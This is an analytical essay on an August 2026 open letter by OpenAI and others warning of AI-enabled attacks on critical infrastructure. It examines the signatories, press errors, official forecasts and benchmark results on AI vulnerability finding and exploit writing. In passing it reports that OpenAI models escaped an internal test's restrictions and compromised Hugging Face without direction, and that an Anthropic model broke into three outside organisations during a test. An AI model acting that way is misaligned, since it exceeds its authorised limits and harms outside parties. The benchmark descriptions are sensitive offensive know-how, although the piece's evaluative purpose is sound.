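# The August 2026 open letter's warning of AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure within months

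## The August 2026 letter and the terms needed to read it

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published an open letter about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to attack computer systems. More than 100 organisations signed it, including OpenAI's main rivals, Anthropic and Google. The letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, is under a thousand words long and is based on one forecast, that "in the coming months" AI-enabled attacks on computer systems will become "far more widespread and sophisticated". The signatories attribute this to the growing ability of AI models around the world, and they name hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure behind the internet among the things at risk. Most of the rest of the letter is advice on how to respond.

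The signatories do not define "AI-enabled". The term usually covers any cyberattack in which an AI model does part or all of the work, from a criminal using a chatbot to write a few lines of code to a model breaking into a network on its own. Some of the forecast is therefore easier to satisfy than it first sounds. The signatories also cite no figures, studies or incidents to support it, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

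The signatories did have recent incidents to draw on. According to TechInformed, in July OpenAI's models bypassed the restrictions of an internal security test and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a signatory that runs a site where developers store and share AI models. OpenAI published its technical report on the incident on 26 August, the day before the letter was published.

### Who signed

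On the first day, OpenAI's page listed 128 names, all of them organisations. Cybersecurity companies are the largest group, ranging from big vendors such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet to start-ups. The rest include cloud and software companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle), chipmakers (AMD, Arm, Micron), banks and payment networks (Citi, Capital One, Visa, Mastercard), insurers, telecoms operators, consultancies and a few companies from other industries, such as General Motors and Uber. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which announced a follow-up programme on 3 September, put the count at more than 150 organisations. Others can apply to join through the letter's page, subject to approval.

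The first-day list has no hospital, water utility or government body, so the warning about hospitals and water plants came from companies that supply and protect such places rather than from the people who operate them. Many of these companies sell AI security products. OpenAI later described the supporters as including "critical infrastructure", which fits the telecoms operators and the firms that clear payments between banks. Meta, Nvidia, Apple and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, are not on the list, nor is any Chinese AI developer, although the forecast is about models "around the world".

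### The technical terms

Much of the letter concerns faults in ordinary software. For example, if the software in a hotel room's electronic lock opens the door for a card it should reject, it has a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. The doctored card that opens the door is an **exploit**, meaning working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Before the flaw can be used, somebody has to find it and make the card, and a good part of the dispute about AI and hacking is over how much of that work a model can do.

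If the maker of a hotel's door locks doesn't know about a fault in their software, the fault is a **zero-day**, a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maintainers and has no fix. Once the maker announces the problem and releases an update, the fault becomes an **N-day** in every hotel that hasn't installed the update. An N-day is a publicly disclosed vulnerability that some systems have not yet fixed, and the N stands for the number of days since disclosure. The **patch gap** is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system. It will be long for a hotel with 300 doors and one technician. Guests there may be less safe during the gap than they were before it, because thieves can now learn from the announcement which lock to study.

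A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The most expensive tier of a chatbot subscription usually runs on one. An **open-weight model** is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it.

A model can be both at once, and a model that trails the frontier by some months may still be good enough for an attacker. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects frontier cyber capability to extend before long beyond a few leading American laboratories, because techniques spread, competitors adapt and open-source alternatives improve. This is the background to the phrase about models "around the world". The forecast could still come true even if every signatory guarded its own models perfectly.

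**Operational technology**, or OT, means the computers and networks that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. In the hotel, the controller that sends the lift to the right floor is OT, but the receptionist's computer is not. Restarting the receptionist's computer to install an update takes a few minutes, but restarting a pump's controller can interrupt a town's water supply, so operators put off updating it. Where an operator cannot patch a system without disrupting an essential service, the signatories recommend "compensating controls", which are other protections around the unpatched machine, such as cutting it off from the internet.

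### What the signatories propose

One of the letter's three principles is that "status quo security won't be enough". The weaknesses the signatories list are old bugs, accounts with more permissions than they need, misconfigured systems, unpatched software, weak authentication and ageing systems that nobody has modernised. They add that security teams, especially those in critical infrastructure, have long lacked resources. None of these problems comes from AI. By the signatories' account, AI increases the danger from faults that organisations already knew about and did not fix.

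Another principle is to give more defenders AI models with cyber skills, so that a small team can do work that would otherwise require specialists, and one organisation's verified fix can protect many others. The remaining principle is a collective response across borders. Here the signatories write that the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive" because no single company should control the future, although a few lines earlier they describe the same advance as the cause of the coming attacks. Both statements can be true if defenders gain more from the spread of capable models than attackers do. The signatories plainly hope they will, but offer no argument for it. Their hope depends on what they call the "defenders' window", the period in which defenders can use AI to fix weaknesses before attacks grow.

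The letter makes requests of four groups, and its request to all organisations is the most demanding. It asks leaders to treat cyber defence as they would an incident in progress, with priority over everything except critical business operations. They should fix their most dangerous weaknesses, check that the fixes work, and set a higher standard for the software they buy and build, including AI-written code. They should also redesign or replace systems so that each user and program has only the access it needs ("least privilege") and so that an intruder who gets past one barrier meets another ("defense in depth"). The letter also advises using cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems.

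**Security companies and their technology partners** should test defences continuously against what frontier models can do, and help operators of critical infrastructure install AI tools and confirm that repairs have worked. The signatories also want these companies to work with the manufacturers of that infrastructure on patches and on interim guidance for customers still waiting for them, and to share threat intelligence and tested response plans.

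The signatories want **governments** to coordinate at local, national and international level and to provide money, starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act. They ask for a faster expansion of "trusted access programs", through which AI developers let vetted defenders use models for security work. They also want hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get defensive AI, authorised testing and practical help. The last request to governments is "Impose costs on attackers", but the letter doesn't suggest how.

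**Frontier AI companies**, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, should provide "responsible model access", significant funding, training and hands-on support, especially to poorly funded defenders of critical infrastructure. They should build tools that show what an AI system is doing while it runs, and make sure someone can trace and answer for the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. They should also invest in authorised testing and in reporting flaws privately to those who can fix them.

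### No deadlines, sums or targets

The letter does not bind its signatories. It contains no deadlines, sums of money or measurable targets, as the Axios reporter Sabin (2026) pointed out that day in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*. TechInformed adds that the letter leaves open which signatories will provide the funding and support, and when. The signatories come closest to setting a target when they ask security companies to judge progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. These are sensible measures, but the signatories set no figure for any of them and don't say who should track them.

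The headline of SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* is therefore misleading, but the article reports three commitments that OpenAI, as leader of the initiative, made of its own and that other coverage left out. OpenAI would subsidise access to its Daybreak security models for public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure operators; let companies have authorised partners test their defences with its models; and continue publishing security tools and findings.

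A week later, on 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, with training, technical support and partnerships. It said it was aiming for defenders to use the subsidised access within six months. Water and electricity operators, state and local governments and smaller banks are among those with priority. After the recent attacks on American water systems, the company had offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. Much of the new commitment takes the form of discounted use of OpenAI's own products, so its value to a water utility depends on whether the utility has staff who can act on what the models find. According to OpenAI's form for expressing interest, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access or a timeline. The pledge places no obligation on the other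 signatories.

### The text and its press summaries

Most people will have learned of the letter through news reports, several of which attribute to the signatories things they did not write. Some of these errors are small. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* attributes the warning to the companies' leaders, but OpenAI's page lists only organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing, Tech Giants Warn* puts "narrowing window" in quotation marks, but the letter's phrase is "limited window".

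The discrepancy over cost is more serious. Sabin writes that, according to the letter, AI is making sophisticated cyber capabilities cheaper and more accessible to attackers. TheWrap's *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* has a similar line about hacking becoming easier and less expensive. The letter contains no such claim. It uses the word "cheaper" once, in the phrase "faster, cheaper and better", to describe defenders' work. It mentions attackers' costs only in its request that governments impose them. The claim may still be right, and Sabin had grounds for it, since experts had told Axios that models sharply cut the time hackers need to understand industrial systems. But it is separate from the signatories' forecast and needs its own evidence.

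Press coverage also changed the meaning of the letter's list of targets. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) describes hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure as the assets "most at risk". The letter gives them as examples of the companies and public services that communities depend on, in a phrase of the form "from hospitals to water treatment plants". The signatories do not rank the targets or claim that a hospital is in more danger than a bank or a power station.

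Three news reports describe the letter as asking more of AI companies than its text did on 29 August, which suggests that some reporters had read a different version. Sabin reports a request that frontier AI companies give defenders their most capable "response models" during major cyber incidents. The 29 August text has only "responsible model access", with no mention of incidents. SiliconANGLE also refers to support during live incidents, and describes the list of requests to AI developers as the longest of the four, when on 29 August it was the shortest. A New York Times report that The Irish Times republished has the laboratories providing "their best AI models". However, SiliconANGLE cites Axios elsewhere in its article and may have relied on it here.

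Sabin's article went online at 17:00 UTC on 27 August, on the hour, as embargoed stories often do. At 21:06 UTC Engadget published *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* (Washenko, 2026), which quotes the request for monitoring tools and traceable agents word for word as it stood two days later. TheWrap also quotes the later version of the sentence on model access. If OpenAI edited the letter after publication, it probably did so within hours. It seems more likely that some journalists worked from an advance draft that the organisers revised before release, but this is an inference, and the letter has no revision note. The request for model access during incidents is best treated as something Axios reported, because the later text above the signatories' names does not include it.

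The reports also differ on timing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) stays close to the original with "in the months ahead". Sabin writes that organisations "only have months" to prepare, which turns a forecast about attacks into a deadline for defenders. The signatories call the window limited but don't say how long it is. "Months, not years" is not in the letter either. It probably comes from a June joint statement by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, which Crellin (2026) quotes alongside the letter in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*. The New York Times report makes the opposite error. It quotes the central sentence without its first four words, "In the coming months", so the forecast has no date.

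## What "in the coming months" claims, and who else says so

How alarming the signatories' forecast is depends on what they expect to happen within months. Warnings about AI and hacking can refer to any of four events:

1. Ability: a model that can mount advanced attacks exists.
2. Access: attackers can obtain such a model.
3. Spread: attacks that use such models become common.
4. Harm: those attacks do serious damage to hospitals, water supplies or other essential services.

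Each of these can happen without the next. Anthropic's Mythos models, for example, had the ability but were not generally available. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the security expert Alex Stamos said in June that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn proof that a flaw is exploitable into a fully autonomous attack. Anthropic had limited both to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Lesser hacking skills were more widely available, in models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7.

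Attackers who have access may also carry on as before. In the year to 31 August 2026, most successful attacks in Britain still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and tricking people, as Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports from the figures of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An intruder who can log in with somebody else's password has little need of a frontier model. (AI may have written some of the emails that did the tricking, which figures of this kind can't reveal.)

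Attacks can also fail. The UK and the EU blame Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people but did not. Constantin does not connect the attack with AI, but an AI-enabled attack that failed would also cause no outage.

The events don't have to come in this order. A single successful attack on a hospital would be serious harm even if such attacks stayed rare. OpenAI's own models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, without any attacker obtaining a model. They took more than 17,000 actions, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), and Anthropic has since revealed that one of its models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during a test.

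### What the official warnings put a date on

The best-supported of the official warnings is about ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling in "months, not years". Its estimate in November 2025 had been a doubling every eight months, measured by how long a human expert would need for the same tasks. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends, as AISI reports in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

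With an estimated doubling time of eight months, tasks become nearly three times as long after a year. With the 4.7-month estimate, they become almost six times as long. But AISI's researchers write that their evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how the models would fare against defended, real-world systems.

The Five Eyes agencies used almost the same words a month later. On 22 June, six officials from the alliance's five countries signed the US National Security Agency's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also wrote that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", which is a claim about how often to redo a risk assessment. In the May and June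 sources, then, "months" refers to a growth rate, a transformation of capabilities and how long a risk assessment stays current, not to when a wave of attacks will come.

Some readers took the agencies' warning to be about public access to AI models. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, a news report on the statement, describes their message as being that advanced hacking models are "months away" from being publicly available. The agencies wrote that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors, but they gave no date for public release. The timing is still a reasonable guess, since CyberScoop reports that open-weight models have run six to eight months behind the leading companies. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), had come closer to giving such a timeline on 30 April, when it advised that it was "no longer safe" to assume attackers would lag the frontier by many months. A guest commentary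 for RUSI, a British defence think tank, also describes Mythos as one of a class of models likely to spread, and notes that a Chinese security company has reported progress with its own system.

The August letter's signatories predict attacks that are "far more widespread and sophisticated". For that to happen, capable models must exist, and attackers must be able to get them and choose to use them. The Five Eyes agencies had put a date on a good deal less than this. The signatories are vaguer about harm, writing that essential services "are at risk", in the present tense and with no date.

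The NCSC gives later dates for both the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and their use against infrastructure. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC assessed only days before the Five Eyes statement that attackers would likely be using AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale by 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, also signed the Five Eyes statement. The two timelines are consistent if "months" refers to when attackers will have the ability and 2028 to when its use will be widespread.

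In November Horne moved closer to the letter's position. Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports his warning that Britain faced a "real prospect" of a record rise in cyber incidents over the next few months, which is weaker than the signatories' "will". For critical infrastructure the NCSC kept to the longer timeline, judging it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on it by 2028 ("within two years" in the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief*). Such an attack might not shut anything down. The agency's latest warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, is again about capability, judging by its title.

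### The signatories' argument as premises

The signatories do not lay out their argument step by step, and they leave some of it unstated. The argument below is a rough reconstruction from the text on OpenAI's page.

1. AI models around the world are getting better at the work that goes into a cyberattack, and will continue to. *Against it:* new models that do no better than old ones on tests like AISI's, or gains that vanish once somebody is defending the target.
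2. Attackers can obtain these models, or others nearly as good. The signatories never write this down, but without it the forecast does not follow. *Against it:* restrictions on the best models that hold, together with open-weight models that fall further behind.
3. Within months, attackers will use the models to attack more often and with more skill. *Against it:* capable models within attackers' reach for a year, while investigators go on finding about as many intrusions as before, by the same methods.
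4. Essential services have old weaknesses that security as usual will not fix in time. *Against it:* AI-enabled attacks that reach hospitals and utilities but get no further, because the existing protections stop them.
5. For a limited period, defenders who use AI can fix those weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them. *Against it:* a backlog of unfixed flaws that keeps growing even in organisations that have the tools.

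The signatories conclude from premises 1 to 4 that attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, and that essential services are in danger. They use premise 5 to reach their practical conclusion that everyone should act now and together.

The "in the coming months" timeframe depends on premise 3, the premise with the least evidence. AISI's measurements are relevant to premise 1, but they don't show what criminals will decide to do. Martin reports that in November British officials cited the surge in vulnerabilities that vendors were finding as a sign of the change, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Because this was only ten weeks after the letter, the absence of a rise does not count heavily against it.

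Informed people disagree most openly about premise 5. John Gallagher, a vice president at Viakoo, a company that secures operational technology, told SiliconANGLE that the signatories are right about the technology but wrong about the defenders' advantage. He said the pace of repair in critical infrastructure is "glacial" because operators have to negotiate every maintenance window, and a plant asset that fails to come back online can cost a fortune. The NCSC, by contrast, holds that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own or run the systems under attack and can change them, though it adds that this takes investment and discipline. Both may be right about different places, since an office network is much easier to change than a pumping station. If Gallagher is right about the pumping station, the signatories' forecast still stands, but their remedy fails there.

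The forecast would be hard to prove wrong. The signatories give no number for "far more", no starting level to compare with and no month by which the rise should happen. If attacks have not increased by February 2027, they can reply that the period they meant has not ended. August 2027, a year after publication, seems a generous limit on what "the coming months" can ordinarily mean. A rise in attacks would support the forecast only if investigators could show that AI had a part in it, since attacks can also rise because of a war or a new criminal business model.

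### How earlier official forecasts fared

The NCSC has published dated forecasts on this subject since January 2024, and they can be checked because they use fixed terms for probability. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years. It expected the main gains in phishing and other deception, and thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. The sign to look for was more attacks of greater complexity and impact, which is close to the signatories' "widespread and sophisticated". The NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in AI during the period, and said that one could change its assessment.

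The forecast about volume is hard to score, for the reason just given about causes. The analysts had better grounds for expecting AI to improve existing methods before it produced new ones. The NCSC was still saying much the same in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

They did less well at predicting what the models themselves would be able to do, although their two-year forecast period ended in January 2026, before they could be proved wrong. Lateral movement, which means working through a network after getting in, was one of the skills for which they expected AI to help least, with minimal gains for states and organised criminals and none for novices. By May, AISI was reporting that Mythos Preview had completed both of its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model starts with a foothold and has to work through the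 rest of the network on its own.

The next forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dates from May 2025. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027, which on the British government's scale means a chance of about 25 to 35%, and said that skilled people would need to stay in the loop. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

They got a surprise a year later, when a model was completing AISI's ranges without help, though the ranges had no defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked a real company without anyone directing them to. By 5 August ASD (2026) was listing the ability to carry out malicious activity "with little to no human oversight" among the threats from frontier models. The 2025 judgement was too cautious about what models could do, but it has held up better as a forecast of what criminals and spies would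 do, judging by the familiar methods in the NCSC's figures to August 2026.

Two other 2025 judgements look sound. The analysts expected most attackers to make do with commercial and open-source models, and they foresaw a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. The letter's requests on behalf of hospitals and water utilities are meant to narrow that divide.

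Horne's tone changed quickly in 2026. *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that on 22 April Horne called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and said he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the models were exposing more vulnerabilities without finding new kinds of attack. Two months later he signed the Five Eyes statement. Official forecasters have erred towards expecting too little of the models, which is a reason to take their warnings about what models can do seriously. They have no similar record of underestimating how fast attackers change their habits, and the August forecast depends on that speed. The NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November, extends the projections to 2028.

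### Arsonists and fire extinguishers

Gallagher also questioned the motive behind the warning. He told SiliconANGLE that for an AI developer to release ever more capable models while warning of disaster within months was "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Many of the signatories sell security products.

Gallagher's arsonist comparison doesn't weaken the forecast, because an arsonist who warns of a fire is probably right. The comparison assumes the danger is real and blames the signatories for adding to it, and Gallagher accepts their technical case. A stronger objection is that companies that profit from fear have a reason to exaggerate how bad things will get and how soon. Against that, the Irish Times mentions AI companies that have asked governments to regulate them and slow development down. That is an odd request from a firm that only wants sales, although rules that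 slow everyone may benefit whichever company is ahead.

A better reply is that the Five Eyes agencies issued their warning two months before the letter, and they have no models to sell. Their advice was to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online, patch faster, replace old systems, control access and rehearse for incidents. The Australian government went further and told its own departments that they did not need the most advanced frontier models for effective defence, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, which is not advice that would help sell those models. Agencies do have budgets to consider, and Horne's November warning came with £130 million for new AI-based defence programmes, but this is a weaker motive than a product launch.

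The reply has two weaknesses. First, the agencies did not quite say what the signatories say. In June they gave a timescale of months for the transformation of capabilities, and Horne warned of a rise in incidents only after the letter. Second, the agencies may have been repeating what the developers told them.

In April, some government cyber agencies were plainly relying on AI developers' own claims. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April. Two days later, ASD (2026) published advice that drew on Anthropic's blog post, introduced the model's discoveries with "According to Anthropic", and cited a December 2025 warning from OpenAI as further evidence. The agency did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether it had sought access to the model, according to Information Age's *Claude Mythos AI spurs cyber warnings for Australian firms*. Singapore, which is outside the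 Five Eyes, also relied on second-hand information. Its cyber agency, CSA, wrote in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 15 April, that such models could "reportedly" cut the work of finding and exploiting flaws from months to hours.

By the end of that month the evidence was better. ASD's advice of 30 April cited AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and their limits, Mozilla's experience of using the model on Firefox, and work by researchers who had reproduced many of the model's techniques with cheap open-weight models. The NCSC had a closer source because it works with AISI and wrote jointly with it about AI for defenders, as AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes.

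The Five Eyes agencies therefore had independent measurements to draw on by 22 June. Whether they used them is unknown, because their statement cites no evidence, and CyberScoop notes that it does not refer to classified sources either. AISI's independence is also limited, because it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. The agencies' agreement with the signatories is some evidence of what the models can do, because AISI had checked the developers' claims itself, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon attacks will spread, which no test of a model can measure.

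## Models that find software flaws and exploit them

The first premise behind the letter is that AI models are getting better at the work of a cyberattack, and this premise has more published evidence than the others. Most of the evidence developers had released by 27 August 2026 is about two parts of that work, finding software flaws and turning them into exploits.

To look for a flaw, a model needs the program's source code and a computer to run the program on. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to that computer and returns the results. The model reads the code, guesses where it has a mistake, writes an input that should trigger the mistake, and runs the program on that input. If nothing unusual happens, the model revises its guess or tries another file. If the program crashes in the expected way, the guess was probably right. Many of the worst flaws are memory errors,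 in which a program reads or writes data outside the space it should use. Ordinary checking tools detect these automatically, so the model can test hundreds of guesses without an expert to check them.

An attacker who can crash a program still has to find a way to take control of it. With a memory error, they may start with only the ability to overwrite a few bytes. They have to turn that into the ability to read and change memory at will, and then to run their own code, without crashing the program along the way. Operating systems and browsers are designed to make this difficult. They randomize the positions of code and data in memory and run risky code in a sandbox, a closed-off area with few permissions, so an exploit often has to combine several flaws.

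This last step remains difficult even for human specialists after decades of research, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym*. Google's bounties suggest how rare the skill is. The company offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and according to Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, it pays even when the flaw is already public.

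### Finding flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. The team put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then read each bug report and threw out the trivial ones. The team looked for zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, because the model could not have memorised them.

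The best-known result is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could have used it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

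The flaw lets an attacker knock a machine offline but not get into it. The team describes two other discoveries at similar length. One is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that testers had tried random files on for years. The team thinks this flaw would be hard to exploit. The other is in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, and the model tried and failed to build a working exploit for it. Finding these three flaws was impressive, but none of them gave anyone control of a machine.

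Anthropic's largest claim, that the model had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, was mostly an extrapolation in April. Human contractors had reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, they had reviewed less than a tenth. Those 198 may also have been better than average, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to its reviewers first. Maintainers had fully fixed under 1% of the potential flaws, so Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of them. They published cryptographic fingerprints of their reports on some of the others, so that outsiders can later check that the reports existed in April.

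Later evidence from the software's developers is mixed. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and credited 271 of them to Mythos Preview. But when the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had his code scanned, the model found one low-severity flaw, and he called the whole affair a marketing stunt. Both results appear in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester (someone paid to break into clients' systems), who argues that curl is a poor test because it is small in scope and other AI tools had already checked it thoroughly. That seems fair, though it also means that how many flaws the model finds depends heavily on how carefully others have already looked.

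Companies with early access reported similar results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that XBOW, a start-up that sells automated penetration testing, found Mythos Preview "extremely powerful for source code audits" but weaker at checking whether an exploit would work. The model sometimes overstated the importance of its findings, and vendors got their best results when experienced researchers worked alongside the models.

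In June, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak* (2026) that its models had found and written fixes for critical flaws in major browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In August the company introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training for security work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the model had found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give a user extra privileges, at least five flaws in a mobile operating system, and three critical ones in a database. OpenAI did not name these products because it was still reporting the flaws to their makers, so outsiders cannot yet check the numbers.

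Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* observes that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false alarms Mythos Preview raises before anyone filters its output. It also argues that models do best on software like the code they trained on, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and are probably least able to find flaws in industrial control systems and medical devices. If so, the published successes are weaker evidence for the letter's warning about critical infrastructure, since water plants and hospitals rely on such equipment.

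### Exploits in tests with the defences off

For years developers measured how well models exploit software flaws with capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on these exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

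That is an enormous gain for three months, but it needs qualification. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, counts an exercise as passed if any one of 12 attempts works. The company attributes much of the improvement to a technique that lets the model keep going after it has filled its working memory. When the outside testing firm Irregular set both models its own challenges, it found no improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1. Irregular did not make full use of the memory technique, which may account for the difference. If so, the newer model had mainly gained the ability to work for longer, which is useful for tasks where most attempts fail.

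By April 2026 these exercises had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic gave it from a public collection, on every attempt. Anthropic tested it on real software instead, where it produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox, compared with 2 for Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6.

The comparison is sound but narrower than it seems. According to Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine and ran the test five times from each, so the 181 successes are out of 250 runs. Almost all of the successes used the same two flaws, which the model repeatedly picked out from different starting points. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and repeated the test, the share of runs in which Mythos Preview got its own code to run fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to hugobowne's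 *Section 3*, a transcription of the card's charts. It still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of runs, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview's 181 exploits relied on only a few flaws. Across both versions of the test, it made full use of four flaws, and Opus 4.6 made full use of one. The total measures reliability, which matters a lot to an attacker who may get only one try. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox and other protections, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over a real user's computer by itself.

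ExploitGym covers far more software. Academics, with some help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, built it from 898 real flaws that had already been fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. With the main defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, Opus 4.6 on 15 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12. Gemini's score was low partly because it often stopped early after classifying a flaw as impossible to exploit.

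These counts include only successes that used the flaw Wang and colleagues had assigned. When any flaw counted, Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the targets and GPT-5.5 into 210, often by switching to a better flaw they found nearby. In a longer trial, Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress within 30 minutes.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own summary of the spring's measurements, adds a test of how much money models can steal from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The test is based on 12 real thefts from 2026 that happened after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model, and was the only model to succeed in all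 12 cases.

### Exploits with the defences on

Real targets have their protections switched on, so Wang and colleagues turned those protections back on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. These standard defences, which anyone can turn on, cut the number of exploits by the best model, Mythos Preview, by about 70%, from 157 to 45. GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. The defences stopped every exploit from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the generally available Claude models.

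**ExploitBench** is a benchmark that measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit of a known flaw while the target's defences stay on. Lee and Brumley built it from 41 flaws in V8. The model receives the vulnerable version and the official fix, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can find the flaw. It has 300 turns, each a round of thinking followed by one action, and three separate tries. Automatic checks then look for 16 abilities, which the designers arrange in five tiers:

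1. reaching the faulty code;
2. triggering the flaw, typically with a crash;
3. controlling memory inside V8's own sandbox;
4. reading or writing memory outside that sandbox;
5. taking over the program and running the attacker's code.

The public models nearly always reached the faulty code and often triggered the flaw, but then stalled. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws, more than any other public model in the main test, but never escaped it. GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code, and only when it worked through OpenAI's Codex software. Mythos Preview did so with 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report 21 because they include successes from a second version of the test, in which the software prompts the model to keep going. Anthropic tested its own models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's designers, who verified them.

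| Model | ExploitGym, defences off (of 898) | Still working with defences on | ExploitBench, runs own code (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 0 (1 with Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | not tested |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | not tested |
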